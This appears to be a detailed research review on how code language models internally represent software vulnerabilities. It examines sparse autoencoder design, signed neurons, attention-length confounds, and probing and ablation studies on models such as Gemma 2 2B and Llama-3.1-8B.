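The same test works on the verdict, but the researcher should use the model's score before it is converted to a probability. Going from 50% to 90% raises that score about as much as going from 90% to 99%, although the probability rises by 40 percentage points in the first case and 9 in the second. Measuring only probabilities can therefore make two independent effects look like an interaction.

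Repeating the test at each layer would show where the combination happens. If the early layers show no interaction and a later one does, both accounts may be correct, with a late hazard feature activating because an early protective feature is inactive.

Ablation can test whether the absence of the early protective feature activates the late hazard feature. If it does, removing the protective feature while the model reads a checked copy should activate the hazard feature and change the verdict to "vulnerable". Removing the hazard feature as well should change the verdict back to "safe". If the verdict stays "vulnerable", the missing protective signal also affects it by a route that bypasses the hazard feature.

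### How sparse autoencoders favour one answer

These tests depend on which features a researcher examines, and common tools make active hazard features easier to find than inactive protective ones. Most sparse autoencoders add to this imbalance because their latents can't be negative. Some use a ReLU, others a JumpReLU, which sets everything below a positive threshold to zero, and TopK versions keep only the *k* largest values. Zhu and colleagues show that all three follow from one standard method for finding sparse descriptions, with the added requirement that no value be negative.

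If a network represents opposite concepts, such as male and female, along a single direction, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs a latent for each or it loses one of them. Suppose a network uses positive values along one direction for checked code and negative values for unchecked code. The SAE might learn a latent for each, and the "unchecked" latent would look like a separate hazard feature.

The opposite error is possible when a network has only a protective feature that is inactive on vulnerable code. The network may then have no latent for unchecked code, so someone who searches for latents that are active on vulnerable examples will find something else, perhaps a latent for buffer copies.

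Searches for danger-related neurons commonly look only for those that are more active when a hazard is present. Al Atiiq and colleagues scored each neuron by its average activation on vulnerable code minus its average on safe code, then kept the 20 neurons with the highest positive scores. This excludes protective neurons that are more active on safe code, because their scores are negative. Ranking by the absolute difference would keep both kinds. The non-target attribution and minimisation that Hesse and colleagues used for image models address the same problem.

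Zhu and colleagues' alternative, AbsTopK, keeps the *k* values furthest from zero, whatever their sign. Given the values 3, −5, 1 and 2 with *k* set to 2, TopK keeps 3 and 2, while AbsTopK keeps −5 and 3. One latent can then represent two opposites. In the paper's example, a latent is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

The researchers trained all three types of SAE on four small language models. One test used a classifier that had learned to confuse profession with gender, because all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. The researchers removed latents related to the unwanted attribute and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. AbsTopK did best at all eight combinations of model and layer. At one layer of Qwen3-4B, it scored 0.35 and TopK scored 0.26, where 1 is full recovery. Results were mixed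 on several other tests. For example, when a simple classifier had to identify concepts from a few latents, TopK scored 0.84 and AbsTopK 0.81 at another layer of Qwen3-4B.

Later results are less favourable. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) trained TopK and AbsTopK with the same procedure on activations from the small language model Pythia-160M and the image model DINOv2.

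| Measure | TopK | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error, Pythia-160M (lower is better) | 0.166 | 0.177 |
| Reconstruction error, DINOv2 (lower is better) | 0.217 | 0.235 |
| Similarity of dictionaries across training runs, Pythia-160M | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| Identifying concepts from latents, Pythia-160M | 0.909 | 0.906 |
| Removing an unwanted correlation, Pythia-160M | 0.381 | 0.330 |

AbsTopK reconstructed the activations less accurately than TopK but learned more consistent dictionaries. It also did worse on the correlation test, although it had done better in the original paper. Nelson and colleagues suggest that the test may favour TopK because it removes latents by setting them to zero, which clearly means "absent" in a TopK dictionary. If an AbsTopK latent represents opposites at −4 and 4, zero is halfway between them.

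On artificial data built from features with both positive and negative values, AbsTopK reduced the error from 0.447 to 0.318, so it helps when features really do take both signs. It reconstructed real activations worse, which could mean that most features in these two networks take only one sign, but Nelson and colleagues attribute the disagreement with the original paper to possible differences in training.

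A signed latent distinguishes a negative value from no activation. A latent at 4 on checked copies and 0 on both unchecked copies and ordinary code looks protective, whereas one at 4 on checked copies, −4 on unchecked copies and 0 on ordinary code encodes something about both checked and unchecked copies. Allowing negative values still doesn't establish what a direction means. Nelson and colleagues count two dictionaries as equivalent even if some entries have opposite signs, because training doesn't favor either sign.

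### Reading both signs of a neuron

Individual neurons can take negative values too. In many current language models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the other number determines the sign of the product. The neuron adds its output vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's activations if the product is positive and subtracts it if the product is negative.

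Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, without first training a sparse autoencoder. The essay counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% had no clear explanation yet. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

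A neuron's positive and negative poles need separate analysis because averaging them can hide a signal. Suppose a neuron's activation is −5 on unchecked copies and near 0 on everything else. A search for high activations on vulnerable code would miss it, and a "vulnerable minus safe" score would make it look protective. But it is a hazard feature with a negative sign, because it is active only when there is danger. A protective neuron would be active on checked copies and near 0 on unchecked ones.

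There is good evidence that negative activations affect a model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose negative activations promote the word "John" in answers about both a password-cracking tool and the author of a Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention "John". *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons in a larger Qwen model have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd.

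Older designs can also carry information in negative values. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* (2025) compares Pythia 1.4B with OPT 1.3B, which uses ReLUs. For one unusual type of neuron, the distinctive pattern in Pythia lies mostly among negative inputs, which its smoother activation function doesn't set to zero, while in OPT it lies among positive inputs.

Cammarata's broader claim is still in dispute. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%. The number grew from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. So even if most poles have one clear function,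 a verdict such as "vulnerable" may depend on far more of them than a researcher can inspect by hand. The study didn't test the 90% estimate.

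## Does Gemma 2 2B find vulnerable code by noticing that safe patterns are missing?

In a May 2026 study, Al Atiiq and colleagues apply the presumption account to a real model, Gemma 2 2B. They call the attention heads that respond to safe patterns "safety detectors" and the overall mechanism "detection by absence". Their experiments give this explanation mixed support. Most of the ablations look more like the removal of a hazard signal, and the attention heads may behave as they do simply because vulnerable functions tend to be longer.

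The researchers used 472 C or C++ functions, half of them vulnerable, from a public dataset called PrimeVul. Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) built the dataset from code changes that fixed known security flaws, as they describe in *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*. The safe functions are the repaired versions and other functions that the same changes left alone. The full dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 safe ones. When three of the dataset's creators checked samples of 50 vulnerable functions by hand, 86% to 92% of the labels were right, depending on the labelling method.

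Al Atiiq and colleagues traced the model's computation with Circuit Tracer, a public tool that Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) introduced in *circuit-tracer*. The tool uses transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, as a sum of a few features. Circuit Tracer then calculates how much each active feature contributes directly to later features and to the model's next word, and draws the result as a graph.

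The paper's example is a function that writes past the end of a buffer. For this function, 1,597 of the 9,944 nodes the researchers examined were active, including 414 in layer 0 and 19 in layer 25, the last layer. The authors conclude that the model detects vulnerabilities with a small, specialised circuit, although these numbers describe a single function. The early nodes in this graph respond to tokens in the code, including the `;;` of an infinite loop. That looks more like responding to a cue for a hazard than noticing a missing safeguard.

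Circuit Tracer's graph of vulnerable code, like the output of other attribution methods, could hardly show a missing safeguard, because an inactive protective feature contributes nothing to it. A researcher would have to trace a safe function and look for features that make the answer "vulnerable" less likely. Circuit Tracer also treats attention patterns as fixed, and Hanna and colleagues warn that its graphs therefore often miss the features that determine where a head attends. The evidence for safety detectors comes from a separate measurement of the heads.

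### Heads that concentrate on safe code

An attention head distributes its attention over the tokens as weights *a₁* to *aₙ*, which add up to 1. Al Atiiq and colleagues measured how concentrated this attention was in two ways:

largest weight = max(a₁, …, aₙ)

entropy = −(a₁ log a₁ + … + aₙ log aₙ)

Entropy is low when a head puts most of its attention on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention evenly. A head's importance score reflects how far these two measures differ between vulnerable functions the model correctly flagged and safe functions it correctly cleared. A negative score means the head concentrates more on safe code. All five of the highest-ranked heads had negative scores. The label L5-H2 refers to head 2 in layer 5, with numbering starting at 0.

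| Head | Importance score | Role the authors suggest |
|---|---|---|
| L5-H2 | −0.49 | Recognising safe syntax |
| L2-H2 | −0.42 | Keyword-based safety checks |
| L21-H5 | −0.41 | Checking safety by meaning |
| L7-H6 | −0.41 | Boundary conditions |
| L0-H2 | −0.41 | Initial processing of tokens |

The attention of L5-H2 peaks sharply at particular tokens in safe code but is diffuse in vulnerable code. Four of the five heads are in layers 0 to 7, which the paper suggests is because the model judges safety largely from local syntax. The paper compares the model to an auditor checking a list of required safeguards, whereas most automated scanners look for signs of known bugs. The paper's explanation is that secure code is far more common than vulnerable code in the training data, so the model learns what safe code looks like and treats anything else as a warning.

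But the rarity of vulnerable code is at least as good a reason to assume a function is safe. PrimeVul has about 33 safe functions for each vulnerable one, so a model that knows nothing else about a function should guess "safe". A lot of code is also safe for reasons unrelated to safeguards. The function that only returns 7 is safe and contains no checks.

The score is also limited because concentrated attention isn't the same as an active protective feature. The attention weights add up to 1 on vulnerable code too, so the head always copies some mix of information forward. The score doesn't measure what the head copies, so it can't show whether that mix includes a signal for "this code has its check". The sharp peaks would be stronger evidence if they fell on length checks and disappeared when someone deleted the checks. Al Atiiq and colleagues report only that the peaks fall on "specific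 tokens".

### What the ablations changed

The ablations test how the components affect the verdict. Al Atiiq and colleagues ran them on functions that the intact model had classified correctly, so accuracy before each ablation is 100%.

| Component removed | All functions | Vulnerable functions | Safe functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Layer 6 | 76.4% | 27.7% | 94.6% |
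| Layer 7 | 51.2% | 19.3% | 63.1% |
| Layer 10 | 75.7% | 19.3% | 96.9% |
| Layer 11 | 48.9% | 6.0% | 64.9% |
| 20 neurons in layer 7 | 82.3% | 50.6% | 94.1% |
| Head L0-H2 | 85.9% | 61.5% | 95.1% |

Removing L0-H2 made the model stop recognising 38.5% of the vulnerable functions, while its accuracy on safe code fell by only 4.9 percentage points. This is what one would expect if L0-H2 carried part of a hazard signal. If it were a safety detector, removing it should have made safe code look vulnerable and left the verdict on vulnerable code unchanged.

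However, the ablation table includes only one head, L0-H2, which is a narrow basis for rejecting the whole claim. L0-H2 is in the first layer, where damage can affect almost everything that follows, and its suggested role has little to do with safety. The result mainly shows that a negative importance score doesn't make a head a safety detector. Ablating L5-H2 would be a much better test.

The 20 neurons also behave like hazard features. The researchers selected them because they were more active on vulnerable code than on safe code. The highest selectivity scores in layer 7 were about 0.25, which the researchers acknowledge seems modest, but they say the difference was consistent across functions. Setting these neurons, roughly 0.2% of the layer, to zero made the model miss about half of the vulnerable functions it had caught. The table has no comparison with 20 randomly chosen neurons,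 so it's hard to know how much of the effect is specific to these.

Replacing the activations of whole layers with their averages had larger effects, but these are harder to interpret because the averages can give vulnerable code part of a protective signal.

Without layer 11, the model called 35% of the safe functions vulnerable but only 6% of the vulnerable ones. Without layer 7, the figures were 37% and 19%. A model that had simply defaulted to "safe" or "vulnerable" would have given both groups the same answer. Instead, the rest of the network tended to push the verdicts the wrong way.

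The paper gives two incompatible accounts of the model's default verdict. In one passage, the model defaults to "vulnerable" when it can't identify familiar safety patterns, and the paper uses this to explain why the ablations hurt the detection of vulnerable code much more than the recognition of safe code. But a model that assumes danger should get worse at recognising safe code when it loses its safety detectors. In another passage, the default is "neutral or safe" and layer 11 actively signals that the code has a flaw. This account fits the ablations better, but it doesn't fit the reversed verdicts.

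Both descriptions could still be partly right if they apply to different stages. Early heads might detect safeguards, and layer 7 neurons might activate when there is a risky operation and no signal from those heads. Later layers would then turn this activity into the answer "vulnerable". The paper suggests something similar, in which a shared core detects safe patterns and more specialised circuits take over when it detects none. This would be the context account, with a real hazard feature in the middle of the network.

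Ablation could also test whether L5-H2 keeps the 20 neurons inactive on safe code. L5-H2 runs before the layer 7 MLP, so zeroing it on safe functions should activate the neurons and change the verdict to "vulnerable". If neither happens, L5-H2 probably isn't what keeps them inactive. The paper's ablations change one component at a time and measure only the verdict, so they can't show this connection.

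### Injecting the average of safe code

The patching experiment gives more support to the idea that the model detects vulnerable code by the absence of safe patterns. Al Atiiq and colleagues injected the average activation from safe code, multiplied by a chosen coefficient. In layers 0 to 9, this changed fewer than 20% of the verdicts on vulnerable code to "safe". The effect peaked at layer 14, where more than 45% changed. With a coefficient of 8, the most effective layers were still the middle ones, 12 to 16.

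The reverse intervention, injecting the average of vulnerable code into safe functions, needed a much larger coefficient to change a similar share of the verdicts. According to the paper, this suggests that the model has a robust prior for safety, while its features for vulnerability are more specific and sparse.

Another reading supports the researchers' main claim better than their own does. Suppose the injection adds the average activations to the existing ones, as the use of a coefficient suggests. If the model relies on a protective feature, the average for safe code contains that feature, so adding it makes vulnerable code look safe. The average for vulnerable code contains little of the feature, so adding it doesn't remove the protective signal already present in safe code. This would produce the asymmetry the researchers observed. If the model relied on a hazard feature instead, the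 asymmetry should be reversed, because the average for vulnerable code would carry the active signal.

This is probably the study's best causal evidence for a protective feature, but there is another possible explanation. If the model only slightly favors "vulnerable" on the functions it flags, almost any disturbance might change its verdict to "safe". One control would be to inject a random vector of the same size. If that changes nearly as many verdicts as the safe average does, the effect isn't specific to safe code. Another control would be to inject the average of harmless functions that have no safeguards. If the model has a protective feature, this should change fewer verdicts than the average of functions with checks.

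### How much vulnerable code did the model catch?

The percentages in the ablation table suggest that Gemma 2 2B raised few false alarms but missed many real flaws. A model that classifies code as vulnerable unless it detects a safeguard should do the opposite.

The accuracy on all functions is an average of the two other columns, weighted by how many functions of each kind the researchers tested. If *p* is the share of vulnerable functions, the row for layer 6 gives

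27.7p + 94.6(1 − p) = 76.4

which makes *p* about 0.27. The other rows give almost the same value. The paper also reports the lowest accuracy more precisely, as 6.02%, which is 5 out of 83. A test set of 83 vulnerable and 222 safe functions reproduces every percentage in the table to within a tenth of a percentage point.

The full dataset has 236 functions of each kind. If the ablation set contains every function that the model classified correctly, the intact model's results were as follows:

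| | Called "vulnerable" | Called "safe" | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 236 vulnerable functions | 83 | 153 | 35% |
| 236 safe functions | 14 | 222 | 94% |

This is an inference, because Al Atiiq and colleagues describe the ablation set as a subset of the functions that the model got right. They may have left some out, so the model may have caught more than 35% of the vulnerable functions. They can't have left out many safe functions, since the set includes 222 of a possible 236. Wrong labels don't explain the misses. At the error rates that Ding and colleagues found, about 19 to 33 of the 236 vulnerable functions would have the wrong label, far fewer than the 153 apparent misses.

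On these numbers, the model answered "safe" for about four functions in five. That doesn't fit the paper's description of it as conservative, or the concern that it will flag safe code whose style it doesn't recognise. Ding and colleagues found a similar tendency in other models. After training on PrimeVul, StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, called both versions safe in 88.3% of the pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions. However, its training data contained about 32 safe functions for each vulnerable one, which would encourage that answer.

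This does not rule out detection by absence. A long function may include many checks but omit the one that matters. A crude safety detector would still activate on such a function and lead the model to classify it as safe, so the model would miss many flaws even if it treated code as vulnerable by default.

The researchers could use their existing data to settle whether L5-H2 determines the model's verdict, by checking the vulnerable functions that the model wrongly called safe. The importance score compares only correctly flagged vulnerable functions with correctly cleared safe ones, so the kind of code and the verdict always change together. If L5-H2 determines the verdict, its attention should be about as concentrated on the missed vulnerable functions as on the safe ones. If its attention is diffuse on all vulnerable functions, including the missed ones, then it tracks something about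 the code that doesn't determine the verdict.

### Longer functions make attention look diffuse

That something could be length. *Mitigating fix reversal* (Bian, Li and colleagues, 2026) divided the functions in PrimeVul's training set by length into five groups of about equal size. Only 0.27% of the functions in the shortest group were vulnerable, compared with 9.38% in the longest, where functions have at least 661 tokens. These rates imply that the longest group contains roughly 60% of the vulnerable functions but fewer than 20% of the safe ones.

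Function length alone predicts vulnerability surprisingly well on this dataset. Bian and colleagues found that ranking the test functions from longest to shortest gives an AUROC of 0.813, compared with 0.836 for CodeBERT, a small code model they trained for the task. When they compared only functions of similar length, the AUROC of the length ranking fell to 0.502, about what guessing would give.

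Length also affects how concentrated a head's attention can be. A head first gives each token a score *s*, and an operation called softmax converts the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Every additional token adds a positive amount to the denominator, so the weights of the existing tokens shrink. Suppose a length check scores 5.7 points higher than every other token. In a function of 100 tokens, the check receives 75% of the attention. In a function of 1,000 tokens, the same check with the same score receives only 23%, and the entropy rises from 1.7 to 5.9. The attention looks more diffuse in the longer function even though the head detects the safeguard equally well in both.

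The gap of 5.7 is realistic. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) gave Gemma 2B, an earlier model than Gemma 2 2B, about 4,000 tokens of code. The highest and lowest scores within a head differed by 5.69 on average. They also proved that if this difference has an upper limit δ, no token's weight can exceed exp(δ)/n, where *n* is the number of tokens, so every weight must shrink towards zero as the text gets longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) states the corresponding result for the entropy of the weights, which must approach its maximum and grow with the logarithm of the length.

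Veličković and colleagues asked Gemma 2B for the largest number in a list, a task unrelated to security, and saw attention in the first layer spread out as they lengthened the list.

If the vulnerable functions in the study were longer on average, heads could therefore receive negative scores without detecting safeguards. A length difference would also explain why the top five heads have the same sign and nearly the same score even though they are spread from layer 0 to layer 21. Length becomes the more likely explanation if most of Gemma 2 2B's other 203 heads also have negative scores, while safety detectors become more plausible if only a few do.

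Comparing only correct answers could further increase the difference in length. If the model tends to call long functions vulnerable, the vulnerable functions it classifies correctly will be unusually long and the safe ones unusually short.

Some code models tend to flag longer code as vulnerable. Bian and colleagues describe a function that reads ZIP files in the operating system SerenityOS. The vulnerable version failed to check the lengths of two fields, and the fix added those checks. CodeBERT flagged the fixed version but not the vulnerable one. When the researchers left the flaw in place and inserted wordless comments of the same length as the added code, CodeBERT flagged that version too. Gemma 2 2B is a different kind of model and may not do this, but the head scores don't rule it out.

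Al Atiiq and colleagues don't mention function length when they describe the importance score or list their limitations. Whether length matters depends on which safe functions they used. Safe functions chosen at random from PrimeVul would mostly be unrelated to the vulnerable ones, and such functions tend to be shorter. Repaired versions of the vulnerable functions would usually be longer, because Bian and colleagues found that 81.1% of fixes lengthen a function. In that case, sharper attention on safe code would be quite impressive, since the added length alone should make attention more diffuse.

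The paper's comparisons between types of flaw may have the same weakness. Al Atiiq and colleagues report 70% more activation for concurrency flaws, where parts of a program interfere with each other, than for memory errors, and conclude that concurrency flaws require more computation. But concurrency flaws may just occur in longer functions, and Hanna and colleagues note that the number of active transcoder features grows in proportion to input length. The dataset also has only nine concurrency flaws, compared with 124 memory errors.

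Differences in which layers are most active are harder to attribute to length alone. For out-of-bounds writes, the effect was largest at layer 2, at 1.99 standard deviations, and quickly faded. Double frees, where a program releases the same memory twice, had another peak at layer 14, at 1.10 standard deviations. A double free is often a danger of commission, because the harmful step, the second release, is present in the code. So the model may well handle it differently from a missing bounds check, though there were few functions of each type.

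Length can't explain the ablation results in the same way, because the ablations compare the model's verdicts on the same functions before and after a component is removed. Length could still have influenced which neurons the researchers selected, since a neuron that responds to anything more common in long functions would get a higher selectivity score.

Matching the safe and vulnerable functions by length and recalculating the scores would largely answer the objection. Another option is to pad the code with comments. Bian and colleagues inserted real comments from unrelated code, excluding any that mentioned checks, errors or safety. If L5-H2 detects safeguards, removing a length check should change its output, while adding such comments should leave it roughly the same.

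The effect might survive these controls. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026) tested linear probes on the activations of 67 models, using pairs of vulnerable and patched code. Even when the two versions differed in length by less than 5%, the median probe scored 0.78, versus 0.64 for a simple method based on word frequencies. So models can encode a difference between vulnerable and patched code that length doesn't explain, but this result doesn't show whether the heads in Gemma 2 2B encode it.

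### The limits the authors give

Al Atiiq and colleagues ran all their experiments on Gemma 2 2B, and they caution that other models may use quite different circuits. They studied only C and C++ code and nine types of flaw, and they consider 472 functions too few to draw detailed conclusions about each type. They also think the neurons they found in layers 7 and 11 each respond to several things at once, and they suggest using sparse autoencoders to separate these responses.

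Their most useful suggestion for this question is to write minimal code examples that activate particular safety detectors as strongly as possible. Researchers could then see whether L5-H2 responds to a bounds check or to something else that safe functions have in common.

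## What do other code models encode about missing checks?

Al Atiiq and colleagues found mixed evidence in one small model. Other researchers, who have studied more than a dozen other models, agree that a model's activations differ between flawed code and its fixed version, and that the difference is much easier to see when both versions are available. It is unclear whether the difference comes from a safeguard or a hazard, mainly because none of the studies reports separate results for missing checks and harmful lines.

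### Comparing two versions is easier than judging one

*When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, from October 2026, covers eight models with 6.7 to 15 billion parameters. The researchers ran them on 6,142 pairs of C code samples from three datasets, each with a vulnerable and a secure version.

Probes trained only on the vulnerable versions of the code distinguished types of flaw well, with a median AUROC of 0.877, although closely related memory flaws were harder to separate (0.58 to 0.72). Probes trained to separate vulnerable code from secure code reached 0.648 at best.

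Code with an SQL injection flaw builds a database query, and code with a buffer overflow handles memory, so a probe can tell these flaws apart by what the code does. The fixed versions of the code do the same things. The models therefore seem to represent the risk context well, but much less clearly represent whether the code deals with the risk.

A third measurement gave a better result. The researchers took the usual vulnerable-minus-safe direction *d* and tested how often it puts the two versions of one program in the right order. For a pair with activations *v* (vulnerable) and *s* (secure), the order is right if

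d · (v − s) > 0

Per-pair alignment is the share of held-out pairs that pass this test, and guessing would give 50%. In Qwen2.5-7B it was 87–88% from layer 3 to layer 23. Averages for groups of models were slightly lower, at 83–86%.

A direction can order pairs well and still be almost useless for single functions. Suppose it simply counted the checks in each function (with invented numbers):

| Function | Checks it needs | Checks before the fix | Checks after the fix |
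|---|---|---|---|
| Packet parser | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Date formatter | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In both pairs, the fixed function has more checks than the flawed one, because each fix adds a check. But the flawed packet parser has five checks and the fixed date formatter has one, so no cut-off on the count separates flawed functions from fixed ones. You would also need to know how many checks each function should have.

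### Protection without the need for it

The same idea in general form is

danger = need − protection

Two versions of one function usually need the same safeguards, so this need cancels out when you subtract one version's score from the other's. A direction that tracks only the safeguards present would then rank the two versions correctly but do badly on single functions, as *d* does. On this reading, the model represents the safeguards that are present, and the second version shows which ones to expect.

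A model that counted hazards would produce the same pattern, though. If the packet parser makes six unsafe calls, the date formatter makes one, and each fix removes one call, then counting unsafe calls orders both pairs correctly. It also fails on single functions, because the fixed parser still makes more unsafe calls than the unfixed formatter. So the result fits the idea that the model checks for an expected safeguard, but doesn't favour it over the idea that the model judges danger by what is present.

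This result also doesn't show that the models fail to represent the need for a check. The vulnerable-versus-secure probes did best on activations averaged over all the tokens in the code. If a unit is active only at an unchecked `strcpy` in a 500-token function, averaging shrinks its signal to a five-hundredth. Averaging also discards the information about which check guards which copy. A small neural network with 64 hidden units did no better than the linear probe (0.635 to 0.644). That suggests the averages don't contain need and protection in a form that a simple classifier can combine, but a richer signal may exist at particular tokens.

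Some of the difficulty may come from judging functions in isolation rather than from the models. The libvirt function that lets read-only callers change a setting looks correct by itself, and readers can tell that a check is missing only by comparing it with neighbouring functions. No probe could reliably classify such a function from its own text, though a probe could still predict which of two versions is patched.

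### Does the direction track safety or just patches?

The researchers point out that the direction may capture code changes in general. Every pair shows code before and after a fix, and fixes probably have a lot in common besides safety. To rule this out, they would need pairs from ordinary rewriting, where neither version is safer. They found few such pairs, since a C++ dataset of these changes contains only 16 examples.

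The direction hardly changes between layer 3 and layer 23, with an average cosine similarity of 0.993 between layers (1 would mean identical directions). Whatever it tracks is therefore mostly in place by layer 3 of 28, which gives the model few layers in which to work out whether a check covers a particular copy. It seems more likely that the direction tracks something simpler, such as the mix of tokens that a typical fix adds or removes.

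An easy test would be to insert the harmless line from the 2×2 design, which rejects empty names but doesn't prevent an overflow. If this moves a function towards the secure end of the direction about as much as a real length check does, the direction is responding to code that looks like a patch.

Code length is less of a worry. Vulnerable code was 20% longer on average in one dataset, DeltaSecommits, but the best AUROC for single samples stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 across the eight models after the researchers removed the effect of length. However, they give no length-controlled figure for the more impressive result, the ordering of pairs.

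The 20% figure is odd because Bian and colleagues found that most fixes in PrimeVul lengthen the function, as you would expect when a fix adds a check. A few fixes that delete a lot of code could make the average fix shorten the function, or this dataset may contain fewer missing checks. Either way, it isn't safe to treat these pairs as a collection of missing safeguards.

Directions also transfer between families of flaws, though not equally well. One learned from buffer overflows correctly ordered 83.9% of the pairs for information disclosure and 80.0% for resource leaks, where a program fails to release something it has finished using. For injection flaws, transfer was only 70–75%. A direction that tracks added safeguards would transfer in roughly this way, because fixes for overflows and leaks often add a missing step, while fixes for injection often replace one way of building a command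 with another. But nobody has sorted these pairs by the kind of fix, and injection code differs from memory-handling code in many other ways.

### Flaws the probe has never seen

A harder test is whether a probe works on projects and types of flaw it wasn't trained on. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained probes on Python functions with four types of flaw (path traversal, command injection, cross-site scripting and SQL injection). The test set was 147 real vulnerabilities of other types that developers had each fixed by changing a single function. No project appeared in both the training and test sets.

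Wiryadi also asked each model whether the function was vulnerable and compared the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The numbers below are the share of pairs in which the vulnerable function scored higher than its fixed version.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | DeepSeek-Coder 33B | Devstral-Small | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 61.2% | 66.2% | 60.8% | 66.9% | 63.4% |
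| Question alone | 43.8% | 49.0% | 33.6% | 48.6% | 50.3% |
| Question with examples | 44.5% | 56.5% | 35.4% | 45.6% | 49.3% |
| Question with reasoning first | 57.8% | 55.5% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 56.2% |

The probe beat chance for every model, so at least part of the signal isn't specific to one type of flaw. The effect is modest, and the probe's lead over reasoning was statistically significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. In early runs, the probe performed at chance on the types of flaw found mostly in C and C++. Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the small samples or the flaws themselves were responsible. This is a concern here because missing bounds checks are mostly a C and C++ problem.

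The models' written answers were much less informative than their probabilities. The models gave the same verdict on the vulnerable function and its fix in 72–97% of pairs, and got both right in only 1–13%.

A model that reacts to the risk context would give the vulnerable and fixed versions of a function the same verdict, since a function that opens files still opens them after the fix. So would a model that calls nearly everything safe. Comparing the verdicts on both versions with those on harmless functions that open no files would tell the two models apart.

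DeepSeek-Coder's 33.6% is well below half. Ties count against the model, which may explain some of the shortfall. The model may also have rated the fixed functions as more suspicious, perhaps because they contain more code about security. Bian and colleagues saw something like this in CodeBERT, which flagged a function only after developers had added the missing checks.

Wiryadi tried several ways of combining the activations from different tokens. For all five models, taking the maximum over single tokens or stretches of 16 tokens worked best. This suggests that most of the signal comes from a few places in the code, which could be either the risky operations or the checks. The study doesn't separate flaws that consist of a missing check from those that consist of a harmful line.

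### Path traversal and disabled certificate checks

The most suggestive evidence about omission comes from *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, published in August 2026. The researchers trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for Python programs the model had written, with separate probes for each of five types of flaw at every layer and at each of the model's 1,024 attention heads.

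Probes on whole layers reached 71–87% accuracy for every vulnerability type, but the results for single heads varied far more. No head reached 65% for path traversal, while 960 heads did for improper certificate validation, where a program doesn't properly check that it is connected to the right server.

Path traversal vulnerabilities often come from a missing check. In one of the pairs, the vulnerable program unpacks everything in an archive, while the safe one skips anything that isn't a regular file. Certificate flaws, by contrast, often come from something present in the code. In another pair, the vulnerable program passes the setting `verify=False`, while the safe one omits it and relies on the library, which checks certificates by default.

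So it is tempting to conclude that the model marks a present hazard almost everywhere and a missing safeguard nowhere in particular. The labels that GPT-4.1 assigned to the pairs don't support this very well:

| Type of flaw | Fix adds a check | Fix replaces a call | Fix deletes something | Unclear | Heads at 65% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 18.6% | 12.4% | 5.1% | 63.9% | 0 |
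| Cross-site scripting | 44.3% | 31.5% | 3.7% | 20.5% | In between |
| Code injection | 15.4% | 58.1% | 6.8% | 19.7% | In between |
| Certificate validation | 22.5% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 57.7% | 960 |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 9.9% | 71.4% | 4.3% | 14.4% | In between |

Path traversal and certificate validation have nearly the same mix of fixes, but their results for heads are at opposite extremes. Cross-site scripting has the most added checks but not the fewest informative heads. Most of the path traversal and certificate pairs have no clear kind of fix, so the labels can't refute the omission-versus-commission reading either. That reading is inferred from five types of flaw, and really from the contrast between two of them.

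Other differences between these two types could explain the result. A certificate flaw often involves the same few words, while a program can mishandle a file path in many ways. A head outputs only 128 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 for a whole layer. A probe on a layer can therefore combine weak evidence from many heads and the MLPs. Detecting a varied flaw may require this, whether or not the flaw is a missing check.

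The labels do make a better test possible. Based on the label percentages, the dataset contains about 1,200 pairs in which the fix adds a check and about 210 in which it deletes something dangerous. Researchers could train a probe on the added checks and test it on the deletions. If the probe tracks safeguards, it should do badly on the deletions, because neither version contains an extra check. If it works on both, the model probably represents something more general, such as danger itself. Pairs with small differences would be best for this test, because in many of the dataset's pairs one program is a complete rewrite of the other.

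### Which heads affect what the model writes?

To find out which heads matter for the code that Llama writes, the researchers gave it the safe and the vulnerable continuation of a prompt and measured how likely it found each one. With *L* for the average log-probability per token, the model's preference for safe code is

margin = L(safe) − L(vulnerable)

They then set one head's output to zero and measured the margin again. Suppose (with invented numbers) that *L* is −0.50 for the safe code and −0.60 for the vulnerable code, a margin of 0.10. If zeroing a head changes these to −0.56 and −0.58, the margin falls to 0.02. The head's effect is −0.08, which means it was promoting the safe version.

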